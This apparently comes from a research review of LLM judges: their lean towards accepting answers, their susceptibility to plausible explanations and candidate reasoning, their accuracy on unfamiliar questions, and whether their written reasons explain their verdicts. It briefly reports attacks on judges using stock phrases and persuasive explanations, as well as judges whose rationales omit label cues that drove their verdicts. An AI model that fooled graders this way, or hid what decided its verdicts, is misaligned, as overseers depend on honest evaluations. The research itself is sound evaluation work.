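*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) provides a less direct test. The study had each of 10 models produce something to a specification, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judge whether the result met the specification. Models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After adjustment for medical exam scores, the odds of reproducing a mistake were about three times as high at perfect self-agreement as at chance level. This would make sense if some models approve the same errors they write. But the link held only between models. A single model did not make more mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently. A model that tends to answer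 "yes" could also look self-consistent on some of the tests, and the study did not separate that tendency from consistency.

### Plausibility stands in for truth

A judge that can't check an answer may rely on how convincing it looks. Language models write wrong answers about as fluently as right ones, so the judge would accept more of both. In signal detection terms, adding convincing text should lower the criterion (c) and leave sensitivity (d′) roughly unchanged.

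*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges accept more answers, both right and wrong, when a short explanation is attached. The study gave 14 judges 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often misread. Each question came with an answer, which was wrong in 96 cases and right in 84, and the judges saw the same answers with and without an explanation. They accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers and 76.7% of the right ones without an explanation, and 70.3% and 87.4% with one. On average c, the judges' threshold for accepting an answer, fell by 0.39, while d′, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, showed no clear change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more right answers offset most of the errors from accepting more wrong ones.

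The study's controls show that fluent writing is not enough to make judges accept more answers, and that an explanation has to support the particular answer. Generic text that looked like an explanation but did not mention the question made judges slightly stricter, raising c by 0.08. An explanation borrowed from another question raised c by 0.95. Persuasive language added little. Across 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, how persuasive an explanation sounded did not correlate with how many more wrong answers the judges accepted.

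The effect also occurs on questions that judges can usually answer. The judges answered 70 easier questions correctly 93% of the time, but persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected on these questions from 84% to 77%. However, on the main questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested the reverse on text questions by making the candidate's reasoning less coherent. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. The share of all answers accepted fell from 91% to 61% for Qwen3-8B and from 49% to 18% for GPT-4o. When the same statements came at the end, acceptance fell only to 86% and 39%. This suggests that coherence influences verdicts,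 but a careful grader might also mark an answer down for a sudden remark about astronomy, since it is a sign that something went wrong.

Plausible explanations can't be the whole cause, because judges lean towards acceptance even without them. The average rates in Cai and colleagues' study imply a c of about −0.46 before the judges saw any explanation. An answer without an explanation can also seem plausible. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* attributes its judges' generous scores to most responses looking strong in isolation, but it did not test this. Plausibility does not easily explain why some judges accept text with no plausible content at all. In *Checking the Checkers*, attacks using single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, though only to 14.6% for GPT-4o.

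### Training rewards agreement

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, this training could teach a model to agree, a tendency known as sycophancy, which might carry over into grading. If so, a model should have a lower c after this training than before it, with little change in d′, and should accept more answers when the prompt presents them as the user's own work.

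This remains a hypothesis. The closest comparison is in Lu and colleagues' study, which included models before and after further training, but that training was for reasoning. It made models less useful as judges of their own answers and more useful as judges of answers from other model families, a difference we would not expect from a general habit of agreeing.

Someone who sends a grading prompt usually hasn't said whether they think the answer is right, so the judge has no stated opinion to agree with. The judges in Cai and colleagues' study became more accepting even though no user was pressing them to agree. Chat models can also be very strict. When Tu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade answers to school-level word problems without showing it the reasoning, it rejected about a third of the correct answers. Approval training could still contribute to the lean, but other influences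 would have to outweigh it in cases like this.

### The candidate's reasoning anchors the judge

A judge that reads a worked solution may follow its steps instead of working out the answer independently. If so, it should accept more answers when it sees the candidate's reasoning, and fewer when it solves the problem first. In the experiment on misgraded sums described earlier, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it solved the problem first, and fewest when it did so in a separate call. Cai and colleagues also found that judges shown a persuasive explanation rejected 13% more wrong answers, in relative terms, if they answered the question before grading. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from following the candidate's steps less, because solving the problem also gives the judge an answer to compare with the candidate's.

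Tu and colleagues varied only whether the judge saw the reasoning. In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. They report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as shares of all answers. Dividing these by the shares of wrong and right answers, respectively, gives the rates below, which are used to calculate d′ and c.

| Judge | Reasoning shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
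|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 84% | 50% | 1.02 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 96% | 86% | 0.65 | −1.39 |
| GPT-4o | No | 89% | 30% | 1.73 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 83% | 29% | 1.51 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 91% | 45% | 1.49 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 75% | 23% | 1.40 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 91% | 29% | 1.88 | −0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 56% | 8% | 1.59 | +0.64 |

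The reasoning made Qwen3-8B far more accepting, as anchoring predicts, but it made DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stricter. DeepSeek's agreement with the correct labels rose from 63% to 76% and Claude's from 76% to 84%. The table suggests that agreement rose because both judges rejected more answers, right and wrong alike, and 77% of the answers were wrong. Tu and colleagues conclude instead that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors, but neither judge's sensitivity (d′) increased. With only 116 right answers, the small drops in d′ could be due to chance, but the shifts in c for these three judges are much too large for that.

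Strong judges are not always stricter when they see reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, seeing its reasoning made every judge in the study more accepting. The effect therefore seems to depend on the quality of the reasoning as well as the judge's ability.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general anchoring effect. Five judges checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and whenever a recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews on screen showed why. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had checked its work, at three levels of detail. The judges caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level. But they rejected 39% of the right recommendations when there was no account and 60% when the account was most detailed. In the sign convention used here,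 c rose from +0.94 to +1.58, while d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7.

Much of this strictness arose because the reviews in that part of the experiment did not say which restaurant they described. Judges gave this as their reason for about 60% of the wrong rejections. Labelling the reviews made all five judges less strict. Even then, three of them rejected more right answers as the accounts grew longer, while two Claude Opus models barely changed.

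The evidence available to the judge may explain why reasoning makes some judges more likely to accept an answer and others less likely. Detailed reasoning contains more claims, and a judge with material to check them against may count any unconfirmed claim against the answer. Without such material, a judge may treat the same claims as support. But the studies also differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues told their judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, and these instructions could themselves have made the judges stricter.

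Hiding the wrong answer to remove the anchor can't help when the judge would make the same mistake anyway. The 79% of repeated errors in Jin and colleagues' study came from models that had not been shown the wrong answer.

### The prompt has no "cannot tell"

Most grading prompts ask for "correct" or "incorrect", so a judge that can't tell whether an answer is right has to guess. If the lean towards acceptance comes from those guesses, adding a "cannot tell" option should remove many wrong acceptances and few correct ones. But having to guess doesn't explain why a judge would guess "correct" more often than "incorrect".

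An expectation that most answers are right could supply the direction. For a judge that wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and treats both kinds as equally bad, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

best c = ln[(1 − base rate) / base rate] / d′

The less a judge can tell from the answer itself, the more it should rely on the base rate. If 80% of answers are correct, the best criterion for judge A is about −2.5, at which it would accept almost 99% of wrong answers. For the more sensitive judge B, the best criterion is −0.8, at which it would accept about 47%. Leaning towards acceptance would then be sensible when a judge can't tell whether an answer is right, and a fault only when most of the answers are wrong. Whether LLM judges expect most answers to be correct is a separate question, and the idea that they lean towards acceptance because they have no "cannot tell"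 option is also still a hypothesis.

A finding by Cai and colleagues counts against the lack of a "cannot tell" option as a full explanation. Their judges could call an answer "definitely" or "probably" correct or incorrect. After seeing a plausible explanation, the judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect", compared with 10% after seeing generic text. A judge that was sure of its first verdict would have had little reason to choose "cannot tell".

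In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the LLM judges did have the option to answer "cannot assess". One criterion was whether a chatbot's reply made good use of a supplied fact, and in 18 cases there was no fact to use. The human raters marked the criterion as met every time, while each LLM judge marked it as not met in 12 or 13 of the 18 cases. That verdict is defensible if the criterion is read literally, but it means that in most of these cases the judges neither abstained nor leaned towards acceptance. To test the option's effect directly, the same judges could grade the same answers with and without it. The test would count how many of the verdicts that changed to "cannot tell" had been wrong acceptances.

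## What happens on questions unlike the judge's training data?

Judges often do worse on unfamiliar material, but most of the drops researchers have measured are only a few percentage points. Unfamiliar questions also tend to be hard, and few studies separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

### What "out-of-distribution" can mean

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" for at least five situations:

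- A trained judge, meaning one that developers have fine-tuned on graded examples, meets questions unlike those examples.
- A judge grades answers from newer or stronger models than the ones whose answers it learned from.
- The question concerns a subject, or uses a language, that is rare in the text the model learned from.
- The right answer depends on events that happened after the judge's training data ends.
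- The question is simply harder than usual.

These situations need different remedies. Fresh examples can help a trained judge grade a new model's answers, but more grading practice would not teach it who won an election held after its training data ends. The situations also overlap, since a question that nobody has answered is both hard and new. By comparing questions that a judge had answered correctly with those it had missed, Krumdick and colleagues tested what the judge knew, which is only an indirect test of familiarity.

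### Trained judges

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested trained judges on new answers and new questions. They had nine models attempt competition-style mathematics problems 20 times each. Older, weaker models were right in 17–26% of attempts, and newer, stronger ones in 42–50%. The researchers paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and trained three small judges on 70,000 pairs from either the weaker or the stronger group. The judges learned from GPT-4o's judgments in one of three ways: by imitating the correct ones (supervised fine-tuning), by learning to prefer correct judgments to incorrect ones (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), or by both.

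A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so guessing at random would score 25%. The table shows percentage scores on problems outside the training set. The trained judges here learned by both methods together.

| Judge | Untrained, weaker models' answers | Untrained, stronger models' answers | Trained on weaker, weaker models' answers | Trained on weaker, stronger models' answers | Trained on stronger, weaker models' answers | Trained on stronger, stronger models' answers |
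|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Every judge that had trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points across the three judges and three training methods (3.6 on average). Before any training, the same judges showed almost the same drop, 2.7 to 4.7 points (3.5 on average). Singh and colleagues conclude that trained judges do not generalise to newer models, but the stronger models' mistakes seem to be harder to spot whatever the judge has trained on.

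Retraining gives better evidence that the training answers matter. Judges trained on answers from newer, stronger models scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on those models' answers than judges trained on answers from older, weaker models, with an average gain of 4.1 points. On the weaker models' answers, they scored 1.1 points lower on average. If the newer training data had simply been better, both scores should have risen. A judge therefore benefits from training on the kind of answers it will grade, and a retrained judge does only slightly worse than the old one on older models' answers.

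Training the old judge a little further on new answers takes less compute than retraining it from scratch. With DPO, the only method Singh and colleagues tried for this, further training raised the three judges' scores on the stronger models' answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while retraining from scratch raised them by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. These scores do not support the paper's conclusion that further training removes most of the advantage of retraining from scratch for two of the three judges.

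The judges also did worse on new problems than on new answers to problems from their training set. The drop averaged 4.9 points and reached 10.2 for Mistral 24B. Before training, the judges' scores on the two sets of problems differed by no more than two points, so a difference in difficulty explains little of the drop. However, the new problems came from the same collection as the old ones, so they were unseen but not out-of-distribution. The judges may have partly memorised the solutions to their training problems, which would give them a reference answer to compare against. Most of what they learned still carried over to new problems. When judging stronger models' answers to these problems, Mistral 24B scored 38% untrained and 71% after training on stronger models' answers.

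The drops were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on stronger models' answers and 1.2 to 4.5 points on new questions. Neither test used a judge trained on one subject, such as mathematics, to evaluate answers in another, such as law, so the study can't show how much of the training would carry over.

### Harder questions and stronger candidates

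In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the difficulty of a problem from the strength of the model that answers it. They had 15 models attempt 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge each other's solutions without a reference answer. They rated a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

On harder problems, judges rejected more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no clear trend. The judges often worked out their own solution and compared it with the candidate's, and on hard problems their solution was more often wrong. On those problems, 39% of the rejections of correct answers contained a mistake in the judge's solution.

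The strength of the model that wrote the solution had a much larger effect on how often the judge accepted wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Difficulty can't explain this gap, because Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem, whereas strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

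These results make it less clear that judges become more lenient on unfamiliar questions. If the questions were simply harder, we would expect judges to reject more correct answers. An increase in accepted wrong answers would need another cause, such as more convincing wrong answers or a judge that makes the same mistakes as the models that wrote them.

### Other languages

Translation lets researchers change the language of a question while keeping its content. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) used 419 pairs of responses to instructions. In each pair, one response objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the pairs into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges graded every version with the two responses in both orders. The table shows the judges' accuracy in percent, with half credit for a tie, and how often a verdict changed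 between English and Chinese.

| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 11.1 |

All four judges were most accurate in English, but none lost more than six points in other languages. Verdicts changed in both directions, and the changes partly cancelled out. For GPT-4.1 Mini, about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and about 4% went from wrong to right. When Yin showed the judges an English answer beside its Chinese translation, they called most pairs a tie and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they did not simply prefer English text.

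Some of the loss may come from the translations. A translator can accidentally repair the worse response or damage the better one, and Yin checked only for mechanical errors, such as missing text or changed numbers. Leaving out the 19 items that failed these checks made little difference. Chinese is also common in training data, so we can infer little from these figures about languages that are rare in it.

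There is little evidence on rare languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-processing research and found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, of which only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damaged good answers in known ways, such as changing numbers or cutting sentences, and asked a small Qwen2.5 model to pick the original. The model was right 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. Each figure is based on only ten original answers, so the sharp drop in Swahili may not be reliable.

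Judges also tend to grade the same content differently in different languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, with a Fleiss's κ (a version of κ for more than two sets of verdicts) of 0.54. Fleiss's κ measures whether the verdicts match each other, so it can't show in which languages they are wrong.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) shows how easily a difference in the texts being judged can be mistaken for an effect of language. Four judges scored texts in 27 languages. In the translation tests, language appeared to explain 32.5% of the variation in scores, but the figure fell to 3% when the researchers left out the one dataset of machine translations, whose actual quality differed between languages. The judges also agreed less in rare languages about which prompts produce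 higher scores. The correlation between their rankings of the prompts fell from 0.46 in languages such as French and German to 0.04 in languages such as Yoruba and Somali. This correlation doesn't measure whether the scores are right, so it can't show that the judges miss more errors in rare languages.

The direction of the errors varies too. For *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a language-tutoring project, GPT-5.2 and native speakers scored 100 samples across ten African languages. GPT-5.2 generally gave lower scores than the native speakers, except on coherence and naturalness, where their scores were close. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, the judge that marked free-text answers too harshly was far too lenient on multiple-choice ones. In a sample of multiple-choice answers, it marked 66.0% correct, while human reviewers marked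 37.9% correct. It accepted 47% of the answers that the reviewers marked wrong, even though it had the reference answers.

This leniency nearly hid a real gap between languages. When the researchers scored the multiple-choice answers by matching option letters, the tested models did 19.8 points better on English questions than on Hindi ones. Under the judge's verdicts, the gap was 3.8 points. If the judge had made errors at the rates found in the human-checked sample, equally in both languages, the gap would have shrunk only to about 10 points. The further shrinkage suggests that the judge accepted wrong answers more readily when the question was in Hindi. The 10-point estimate is rough, partly because the reviewers also marked an answer wrong if it gave the right option for a bad reason, which letter matching ignores.

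### Specialised subjects

The most striking failure in a specialised subject is GPT-4o's marking of an exam in Polish public procurement law. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on a case. The official examiners and GPT-4o each marked the judgments out of 100. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

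| Model that wrote the script | Examiners' total | GPT-4o's total | Examiners' mark for use of law (out of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for use of law (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so the examiners failed all three scripts and GPT-4o would have passed them comfortably. GPT-4o also gave the best and worst scripts nearly the same mark. The examiners found that the models had cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions and reasoned inconsistently. They said GPT-4.1's script looked like a genuine ruling until they read it carefully. GPT-4o's marks for style and language were close to the examiners' marks on two of the three scripts.

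The study shows that a judge can be badly wrong about specialised work, but not that unfamiliarity was the cause. GPT-4o graded only three scripts, and no comparable essays on a more familiar legal system. It may be too generous with long, fluent essays on any subject. Missing knowledge also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was given the correct analysis.

A judge did much better on another Polish exam. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded open-ended answers using reference answers and agreed with medical experts at a κ of 0.649. This is well short of perfect agreement, and the judge often relied on surface overlap with the reference, but it suggests that a specialised exam in Polish does not by itself make a judge useless. The judge was newer than GPT-4o and the task was different, so comparing the two studies doesn't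 reveal why the results differed.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with physicians on five clinical grading tasks. Some of the cases were public and others were private, which gives a rough test of familiarity. On published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the best of three leading models agreed with physicians on 87% of scores, while physicians agreed with each other on 92%. On two sets of cases that had never appeared online, the best judge's agreement with physicians was 84% and 68%, compared with 95% and 67% among physicians. On real emergency-department cases, which were also private, it was 91%, compared with 88% among physicians. The best judge fell short of the physicians on one public set and one private set, and matched them on the other two private sets.

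Choosing the best judge for each task hides large differences between judges. On the unpublished diagnostic cases where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68%, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 28–30%. They tended to be too strict, giving average scores of 59% and 57%, while the physicians gave 74%. Buckley and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on 93 graded responses from just two of these cases, and its agreement rose from 46% to 61%. Two cases can't teach a model much medicine, so it probably learned how these physicians apply the marking scheme. Some of the judges' apparent lack of expertise may therefore be unfamiliarity with the physicians' standards.

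A judge's agreement with experts also falls where experts disagree with each other. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader reached a κ of 0.861 against the majority verdict of three physicians. Its κ was lower, at 0.697, on whether an answer applied medical evidence properly, but individual physicians scored 0.48 to 0.69 on the same items. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found the same pattern across studies. Agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts from records, and from 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety, where physicians also disagree more.

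Even current judges can rank specialised systems badly. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), judges and specialists generally agreed on the best tool but ranked the others differently. The correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, but self-preference can occur on familiar questions too.

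### Unfamiliar or merely harder?

The best evidence that judges get sharply worse comes from tests with stronger candidates, whose wrong answers they accept far more often. The declines measured in trained judges are real but mostly moderate. Some results for rare languages and specialised subjects are very poor, but it is still largely an assumption that unfamiliarity caused them.

The effect of unfamiliar questions is hard to study mainly because developers of leading models do not publish their training data. Researchers have to guess what is unfamiliar from signs such as a rare language, a narrow subject or a recent date. Questions in rare languages or on narrow subjects often have other difficulties too, including poor translations, complex reasoning and disagreement among the experts who supply the labels.

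Dates offer a cleaner test, because a model can't have learned about events after its training data ends. Most of the existing evidence is about models answering questions rather than judging answers. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, describes earlier work in which language models did worse on text from after their training period. In medicine, models often gave outdated answers to questions where the evidence had changed. A judge with the same outdated information could make both kinds of error more often.

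To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, researchers could write matched questions about recurring events, such as league titles or interest-rate decisions, that happened before and after the end of a judge's training data. Each question would have one correct answer and one wrong answer of the same kind, so the base rate of correct answers would be 50%. The judges would have no web access. The perovskite study that supplied the rates for judges A and B does part of this by splitting its questions by date.

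Matching alone would not be enough, since the later events might happen to be harder to judge. A second judge with more recent training data could grade the same answers, including those about events that only it could have learned about. The effect of unfamiliarity on false acceptances would then be

(older judge's rate on later events − its rate on earlier events) − (newer judge's rate on later events − its rate on earlier events)

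Suppose the older judge accepts 30% of wrong answers about earlier events and 65% about later ones, while the newer judge accepts 25% and 30%. The older judge's rate rises by 35 points. The newer judge's rises by 5, which suggests that the later questions are slightly harder. Subtracting those 5 points from 35 gives an estimated effect of unfamiliarity of 30 points. The same calculation for false rejections would show whether the older judge had become more lenient or just less accurate.

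Two further comparisons would help explain the result. If missing knowledge causes the gap between the judges, giving both a news report of each event should close most of it. If the older judge relies on outdated beliefs, it should accept last year's champion more readily than a team that has never won.

Researchers can't rely on dates for subjects and languages that were already rare before the training data ends. They could instead use a judge whose training data is public and count how often each fact appears there. They could then compare rare and common facts that the judge grades equally well when it has a source, and check whether it does worse on the rare ones without one.

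## Do a judge's written reasons explain its verdict?

A judge's written reasons can be false, or they can be true and still leave out what decided the verdict. When researchers attached irrelevant labels to answers, many verdicts changed, but most judges rarely or never mentioned the labels. Few studies have tested whether judges' reasons get worse on unfamiliar questions.

### Three ways a rationale can fail

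- A fabricated rationale states something false about the facts, the candidate answer or the source. When GPT-4 misgraded the bookshop question, it wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 makes 295.
- An unfaithful rationale leaves out what determined the verdict, even if every sentence in it is true. A judge might prefer an answer because a label says an expert wrote it, and then praise only its clarity.
- A post-hoc rationale is one the judge composes after the verdict is settled. Any prompt that asks for the verdict first and the reason second produces one, because a language model writes its output in order and can't go back to change the verdict.

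A rationale can have more than one of these faults. A post-hoc rationale can still be accurate if the judge had a good reason and reports it correctly, but writing it did not test the verdict.

A reader can find a fabricated statement in a judge's reasons by checking it against the answer or the source. An influence on the verdict that the reasons omit is harder to find, because researchers have to change the suspected influence, keep everything else the same and see whether the verdict changes.

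### Why asking for reasoning first is not enough

Many grading prompts ask for reasoning before the verdict. But reading the answer may already make one verdict more likely, and the judge may then write reasoning that leads to it. GPT-4 wrote out its bookshop sum before giving its verdict, but the total it gave matched one of the candidate answers instead of what the numbers add up to.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how far an influence can bypass written reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. The models reasoned in writing and then answered. The researchers took the reasoning a model had written without the hint, added the hint to the question, and measured how much more probable the hinted answer became:

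direct effect = P(hinted answer, given the hint and the original reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and the original reasoning)

The reasoning is the same in both terms, so any increase must be a direct effect that didn't pass through the reasoning. With the professor hint, this direct effect was often about as large as the effect through the reasoning.

A cruder test replaces the reasoning with three dots. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to cases where a hint had changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention the hint. In three small models, removing the reasoning changed the answer in at most 60% of these cases, and often in far fewer. These models were answering multiple-choice questions, not judging answers, but a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is also a choice between fixed options.

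### Labels that change verdicts

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether judges report irrelevant influences on their verdicts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each of 100 pairs of explanations written by Reddit users and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the researchers added an invented label stating who had written each text, or when. They then swapped the labels without moving the texts.

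GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labeled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must therefore have depended on the labels, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With labels naming an expert and an unknown source, the gap was 18 points (62% against 44%). Gemini's largest gap was on the stories. It chose the first story 83% of the time when that story was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 61% of the time when the labels were swapped. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its rationales.

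*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the story results for three kinds of label. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first story when the labels were swapped.

| Judge | 2025 or 1950: shift | Rationales mentioning it | Human or language model: shift | Rationales mentioning it | Educated or uneducated: shift | Rationales mentioning it |
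|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

All the shifts favoured the newer, human or educated author. Across all six kinds of label, the paper reports an average shift of about 23 points on the stories and 18 on the factual explanations. About 10% of rationales for the explanations mentioned the label, and no more than 2% of those for the stories did.

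A judge doesn't need to mention a label that had no effect on its verdict, so a low rate of mentions is not necessarily a fault. But when swapping the labels reverses a verdict, at least one of the two verdicts must have depended on the labels. With a shift of 71 points, a judge that always reported this influence would mention the label in at least 35% of its rationales, but Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned it.

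Some judges did mention the labels, but their verdicts still shifted. On the factual explanations, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales and its verdicts shifted by 32 points, while Gemma 3 27B mentioned it in 46% and shifted by 37 points. The same two judges mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% and 25% of their rationales on the explanations, although swapping those labels changed their choices by at most three points. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no rationale mentioned them. Researchers therefore can't tell what influenced a verdict by counting mentions unless they also measure whether changing the label changes the verdict.

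Two features of these experiments limit what they show about judges in general. First, the prompt asked for the chosen response and then a brief reason, so every rationale came after the choice. A judge that reasons before choosing might mention the labels more often. Second, some of the labels were relevant. A reader could sensibly trust a 2025 explanation of a scientific question over one from 1950, so following the date is not clearly a mistake, though leaving it out of the rationale still misleads the reader. Choosing a story because its author was educated is harder to defend.

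The two studies do not independently confirm each other. They share a design, all three researchers from the first study also worked on the second, and nearly all the figures for GPT-4o are identical.

### Meaningless labels and locked evidence

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, removed differences in quality between the texts. In most of their tests, the same language model wrote both summaries of a document as paraphrases of each other. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 of them a tie and the other 92. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then judged 1,000 pairs under several conditions:

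- The labels were hidden.
- The "true" labels presented the first summary as a language model's work and the second as the output of an older program that extracts sentences.
- The labels were swapped.
- The labels were official-looking badges that carried no information.
- The judge saw the swapped labels, gave a verdict and then learned the "true" ones.

The table shows how many times, out of 1,000 pairs, each judge chose the first summary when asked directly for a verdict and a short explanation. The last column shows how many pairs each judge called a tie under the study's proposed remedy, as a range across the same four conditions.

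| Judge | First summary chosen, labels hidden | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless labels | Ties under the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 923–937 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 917–924 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 816–825 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 872–885 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 890–897 |

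With the labels hidden, the judges chose each summary about half the time and never declared a tie. Labels of any kind made their choices far more lopsided. Swapping the labels did not reverse those choices, so the judges were not simply preferring work credited to a language model. Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary every time under both sets of labels.

The final condition supports the same conclusion. After learning the "true" labels, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts. Mistral changed 76%, even though it had always chosen the first summary when it saw those labels from the start. The judges seem to have changed many verdicts because they were told the earlier labels were wrong, regardless of what the new labels were.

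The remedy, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps. First, without giving a verdict, the judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note, and the notes are then locked. Next, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes. Finally, it combines the scores into a verdict and justifies it from the same notes. With this method, the number of ties changed by no more than 14 in 1,000 whichever labels the judge saw, and judges changed only 5–22% of their verdicts after learning the "true" labels.

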